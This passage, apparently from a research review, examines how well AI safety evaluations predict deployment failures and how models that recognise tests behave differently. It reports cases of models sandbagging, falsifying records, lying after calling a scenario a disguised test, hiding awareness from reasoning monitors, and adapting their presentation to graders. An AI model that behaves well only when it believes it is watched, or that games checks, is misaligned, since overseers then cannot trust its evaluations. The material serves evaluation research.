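Because WildChat is public, Sheahan and Carroll could also compare 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge the replies to 10,000 prompts. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also governs serious cases, or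 that common minor faults may largely determine Petri's scores too. GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the order, but that check can't rule out a bias shared by both judges.

Nobody has checked the WildChat forecasts for other companies' models against those models' real failure rates, which would require the companies' logs. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so its conversations may represent ChatGPT's traffic better than other products' traffic.

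### Simulated customers at Nubank

A developer without suitable logs can also simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated tools and synthetic customers played by a language model. The customers respond to what the agent says, so a problem can develop over several messages. OpenAI's method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react. However, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

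Nubank compared 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones for four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. Five automatic graders checked, for example, whether the agent failed to reissue a card. The versions' average scores in simulation correlated strongly with those in production. But with only four versions, even a perfect match between the simulated and real rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

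Nubank uses the simulation to choose which candidate models to try on real customers, not to forecast a failure rate, so Alcobaça and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to reproduce the production figures exactly. In a live A/B test of one model chosen this way, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for human support rose by 8.82 percentage points. This is good evidence that the screening works, but the test measured service quality rather than safety. Using invented customers also reintroduces the difference between the mix of prompts in testing and in deployment, which random sampling of real traffic was meant to reduce.

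### Errors that a comparison after release cannot reveal

Comparing forecasts with measured rates does not test the measurement gap, because the same grader produces both figures. If the grader misses half of the harassment in both simulated and real replies, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. A grader can also flag harmless replies. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on the Challenging Prompts about hate, but OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate offensive text, and its policies allow such translations.

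Graders that read the model's reasoning can also miss misbehavior if a new model reveals less of its intentions there. Flags then become rarer in both the simulation and real use, so the forecasts still appear accurate. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a researcher on the deployment simulation study, as "deeply worried" by this trend.

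The study also covered only part of ChatGPT's traffic. It left out business customers, the API, Codex (except in the separate test with simulated tools), temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Failures might be more common in some of these conversations, since someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat. The comparison can't show whether they are, because both the forecasts and the measured rates exclude these conversations.

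Old conversations are a poor guide to new uses, because they contain few examples of what users will ask when a model gains a new tool or becomes good enough for work that nobody gave its predecessor. The 2.5-fold limit on errors from the prompts comes from successive models in one series, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would hold after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

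OpenAI says its experiments also could not be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if a sample of that size contained no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/n, or 1.5 per 100,000. The forecast for extremism corresponds to about two flagged replies. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that draws the riskiest conversations more often, but this would still miss any failure that none of the old conversations can trigger.

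The method therefore measures only everyday failures well. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, describes the results on ordinary ChatGPT prompts as "fully mundane alignment concerns". A forecast of such failures gives little information about a catastrophe that might happen once. OpenAI still uses red-teaming and deliberately difficult tests for that risk.

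## Models that recognise a test

Analyses of fixed-design and random-design error both assume that a model's response probabilities for a given prompt are the same wherever the prompt appears. If a model refuses a request in a test but sometimes complies with it in a product, the request has two failure probabilities, and a benchmark estimates only the one in the test. Adding items or sampling them more carefully makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the failure probability in the product. In the identity, the difference between the two probabilities is counted in the behaviour-change gap, G − M.

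A language model receives nothing but its input, so the difference must come from something in that input. A test might contain an implausible company, a tool that returns placeholder data or a question laid out like an exam. If a developer could reproduce a user's input exactly, including the system prompt and tool results, the model would respond with the same probabilities as in use, however good it was at recognising tests. (When the cue is wording that no user would send, the identity strictly counts its effect in the prompt-mix gap. A forecast of the deployment rate needs only the sum of the two gaps.)

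Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it are separate matters, and the gap depends on both. Suppose a model fails with probability a when it takes a request for a test and with probability b when it takes it for real use. If it recognises a test in a share r of test runs and wrongly sees one in a share s of real conversations, then

G − M = (r − s) × (b − a).

Suppose a model believes it is being tested in 99% of test items and 5% of real uses, and fails 0.1% of the time when it believes this and 1% of the time when it doesn't. Its failure rate is then 0.109% under test and 0.955% in use. A million test items would estimate the first rate very precisely but would not estimate the second. If the model fails equally often whether or not it believes it is being tested, the two rates are the same, even if it recognises every test. If it fails more often when it believes it is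 being tested, perhaps because it complies more readily when nothing seems to be at stake, the test overstates the risk.

### Three measures of awareness

The most direct way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than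 its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat such figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. The bound depends on the model answering honestly and the question being a good one. Using a set of questions chosen for one model lowered the AUROC of others by up to 0.08.

Stated awareness is narrower, and is measured by a monitor that searches the model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such statements in up to a third of runs when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for scheming. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. But *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, reports 10% to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits, so the rate depends heavily on the test. Models that don't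 write out their reasoning state awareness less than 1% of the time.

The third measure is metagaming, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI research blog, 2026). One model, told not to use code for its calculations, reasoned that it should obey because someone might inspect its tool calls. It did not need to decide whether it was in a test, in training or in use. Such reasoning is a problem in all three settings because the model might stop behaving well if it concludes that nobody is watching.

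### GPT-5.2 under test and in use

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with a varied set of traditional tests, including tests for scheming and cheating, competition mathematics, and public and private coding tasks. They used separate calls to GPT-5.2 as the detector and the monitors.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
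|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector's two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, well above any reported in *EvalDetectBench*. Much of the difference probably comes from the material being classified. The detector relied largely on obvious cues that ordinary ChatGPT conversations seldom contain, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

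The detector also read the finished transcript and had no other task, so the model may recognise far fewer tests while it is working. If recognition lowered the failure rate by one percentage point, the gap would be about 0.94 points using the detector's figures, but between 0.01 and 0.27 points using the stated rates.

Replaying real conversations removed most of the difference. When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to its own users' past messages, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. An actual forecast is a little harder, because a new model continues an old model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that how real a conversation looks to every judge depends on which model produced it, even after up to nine of the last messages are regenerated. This made little difference in the one available check, where GPT-5.4 stated awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated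 replies to GPT-5.2's users and in 2.2 of every 100,000 real ones.

So deployment simulation keeps r close to s, which makes the product in the formula small whatever the effect of recognition. A developer who relies on traditional tests needs to know b − a, because those tests don't ensure that r is close to s.

### Experiments on how behaviour changes

Researchers can change whether a model appears to believe it is being tested by steering, which adds a chosen pattern to its internal activations while it writes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested fell and its misaligned behaviour rose. According to Longterm Wiki, stated awareness fell from about 80% to between 0% and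 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. In the formula, b is therefore larger than a, and the ordinary test overstated the model's safety. The size of the effect is less certain, because a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also become easier to fool in real use.

OpenAI and Apollo found an effect in the same direction in 2025. Special training reduced covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%, but the models often recognised the tests. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...*, the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced scheming, so part of the improvement may appear only in tests.

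*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports a simpler experiment in which researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the models' behaviour. The models said more often that they were being tested, and their bias shrank greatly. This effect suggests that they had not already been acting on an unstated suspicion of a test.

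Other models become less safe when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered open models towards and away from awareness and measured how often they carried out harmful tasks:

| Model | No steering | Steered towards awareness | Steered away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
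| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Awareness of being tested raised the failure rate for QwQ and Distill-Qwen, perhaps because they treated the test as a harmless exercise and tried to do well at it. For Qwen3, reducing awareness doubled the failure rate. Applying the same correction for awareness to all three models would therefore make the estimate worse for at least one of them.

Whether a model complies more or less often when it recognises a test may depend on what it takes the test to be about. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes reasoning that the user is testing the model's ability from reasoning that the user is testing its boundaries. On requests from the safety benchmark FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often with the first kind of reasoning. In a paired comparison on 52 requests with 50 continuations each, it refused 21.9 points less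 often. Without the 21 most influential requests, the difference falls to 4.6 points, so those 21 account for almost 90% of the effect. An average shift can therefore come mainly from borderline requests, and a benchmark with few of them would show little change.

In the broadest comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 small open models, with and without an added sentence about the situation. Compliance averaged 18.0% with no added sentence, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both sentences therefore lowered compliance by nearly the same amount. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores make models look safer than they are in deployment, but these averages don't establish this. Real users rarely say that their situation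 is real, and the requests with no added sentence come from a well-known benchmark, so it is unclear which of the three conditions is closest to ordinary use.

The choice of outcome can also exaggerate the effect. In 2,587 matched pairs of tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B firmly refused 16.5% of the tasks presented as real and 10.7% of those presented as hypothetical, but compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Nearly all the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, which may or may not be harmful.

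### Whether awareness makes scores too favourable

Some evaluators already treat a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to distrust good results. Apollo had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give an assessment of its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) attributes this decision to the model stating that it was being tested so often that Apollo's tests had become unreliable. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about open models. According to the summary of their work in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, newer models state this awareness more often, which inflates measured safety. In one model, about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate, with no other change to its training.

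OpenAI partly concedes this point when it cautions readers about relying on GPT-6 Astra's alignment results and asks them to take its findings on evaluation awareness into account. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, goes further. In one contrived scenario, Astra's reasoning contained metagaming at least half of the time. The post argues that a model as capable as Astra should recognise tests more often than its predecessor but say so less often, so it is plausibly hiding some of its awareness. This is possible, but it makes the measure uninformative, because high and low rates of stated awareness would both count as evidence of a problem. Testing the argument would require a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

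There is good evidence that measures of test recognition need to cover more than what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often under test than in use. They removed every detected mention of a test from the models' reasoning, but the models still used type hints more often under test, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the researchers trained this behaviour in deliberately, the result shows only that a model can respond to a test without mentioning it.

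Researchers have tried to measure unstated awareness in ordinary models from their internal activations. One Anthropic method translates activations into text. The blogger jeibros, in *Claude knows when you're testing it*, reports that this method found unstated awareness in under 1% of real Claude.ai transcripts and in 16% to 26% of transcripts from safety tests. Heidari and colleagues found an internal distinction between test and real prompts in all six open models they examined, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness. The internal signal hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. Its correlation with stated awareness was below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations was a better predictor.

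A signal of this kind may reflect only the format of the prompts. Nayan and colleagues checked this with 5,733 prompts that combined benchmark and casual formats with test and real-use purposes. When format no longer indicated purpose, Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Both had classified almost all benchmark-format prompts as tests. These are small models, and the best small model tested still scored 0.622, but GPT-5.2's detector relied on similar cues. A model may react to an exam-like layout without inferring whether its actions have consequences.

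Many models also behave badly in tests they have recognised. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model submits answers about power-seeking and is then asked to give a copy to a safety board that supposedly can't see the originals. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Schoen, describes a run in which the model reasoned that "this is obviously a disguised test of deception" and then lied anyway. During o3's capability training, Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw metagaming increase in this scenario, while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level.

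Metagaming and misaligned actions rose or fell together over the later stages of o3's training. In a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of whether it falsifies records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. If awareness of being tested simply made models behave better, one would expect the two rates to move in opposite directions, though training also changed much else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the second test stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down.

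According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to cheating contained hidden awareness of a grader, compared with about 3% in deployment. This awareness changed how the model presented its work, for example by adding caveats, but not the code itself. A scorer that rewards caveats would still give a misleading result.

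Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) provide the most direct evidence for a small effect. They inserted sentences about being tested into open models' reasoning, or removed them, and saw little change in behaviour. Jonnalagadda's *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* (2026) looks at the prompts instead. Across six models, refusal rates were 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points higher on prompts from tests than on prompts from real use, and the prompts predicted refusals better than the models' stated awareness of being tested did.

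The two results are compatible. Editing the reasoning changes what the model has written about the test but leaves the cues in the prompt, and the type-hint experiment shows that a model can still respond to those cues without mentioning the test. The difference in refusals also does not establish that awareness has a large effect, because the test prompts differed from the real ones. The test prompts may ask for worse things, in which case the extra refusals are part of the prompt-mix gap.

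### An experiment that could decide the question

To isolate the effect of test cues, an experiment would change only those cues and keep the requests, model and scorer the same. A developer could take a random sample of real conversations and generate the next reply twice, once in a copy of the product and once in the same copy with cues from the developer's usual tests, such as placeholder tool results or a note about grading. A third version, with irrelevant text of the same length as the cues, would show whether any extra text has the same effect. Comparing replies from the first version with those users actually received would show whether the copy was faithful.

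If recognising a test makes scores too favourable, adding the cues should lower the failure rate, with the largest drop for the kinds of request where the cues raise recognition most. If recognition has little effect, the recognition rate measured by the detector could rise from about 5% to nearly 100% without changing the failure rate. The scorer should count harmful answers, because counting refusals would treat an ambiguous reply as a failure.

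Existing studies have used parts of this design. Williams and colleagues used real conversations but did not add signs of a test, and the experiments that did add them used artificial tasks or benchmark prompts. Rarer failures require larger samples. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, a developer would need about 2,300 replies in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall from 20 to 10 failures per 100,000 replies, it would need about 235,000 in each, more than the 200,000 conversations in OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.2.
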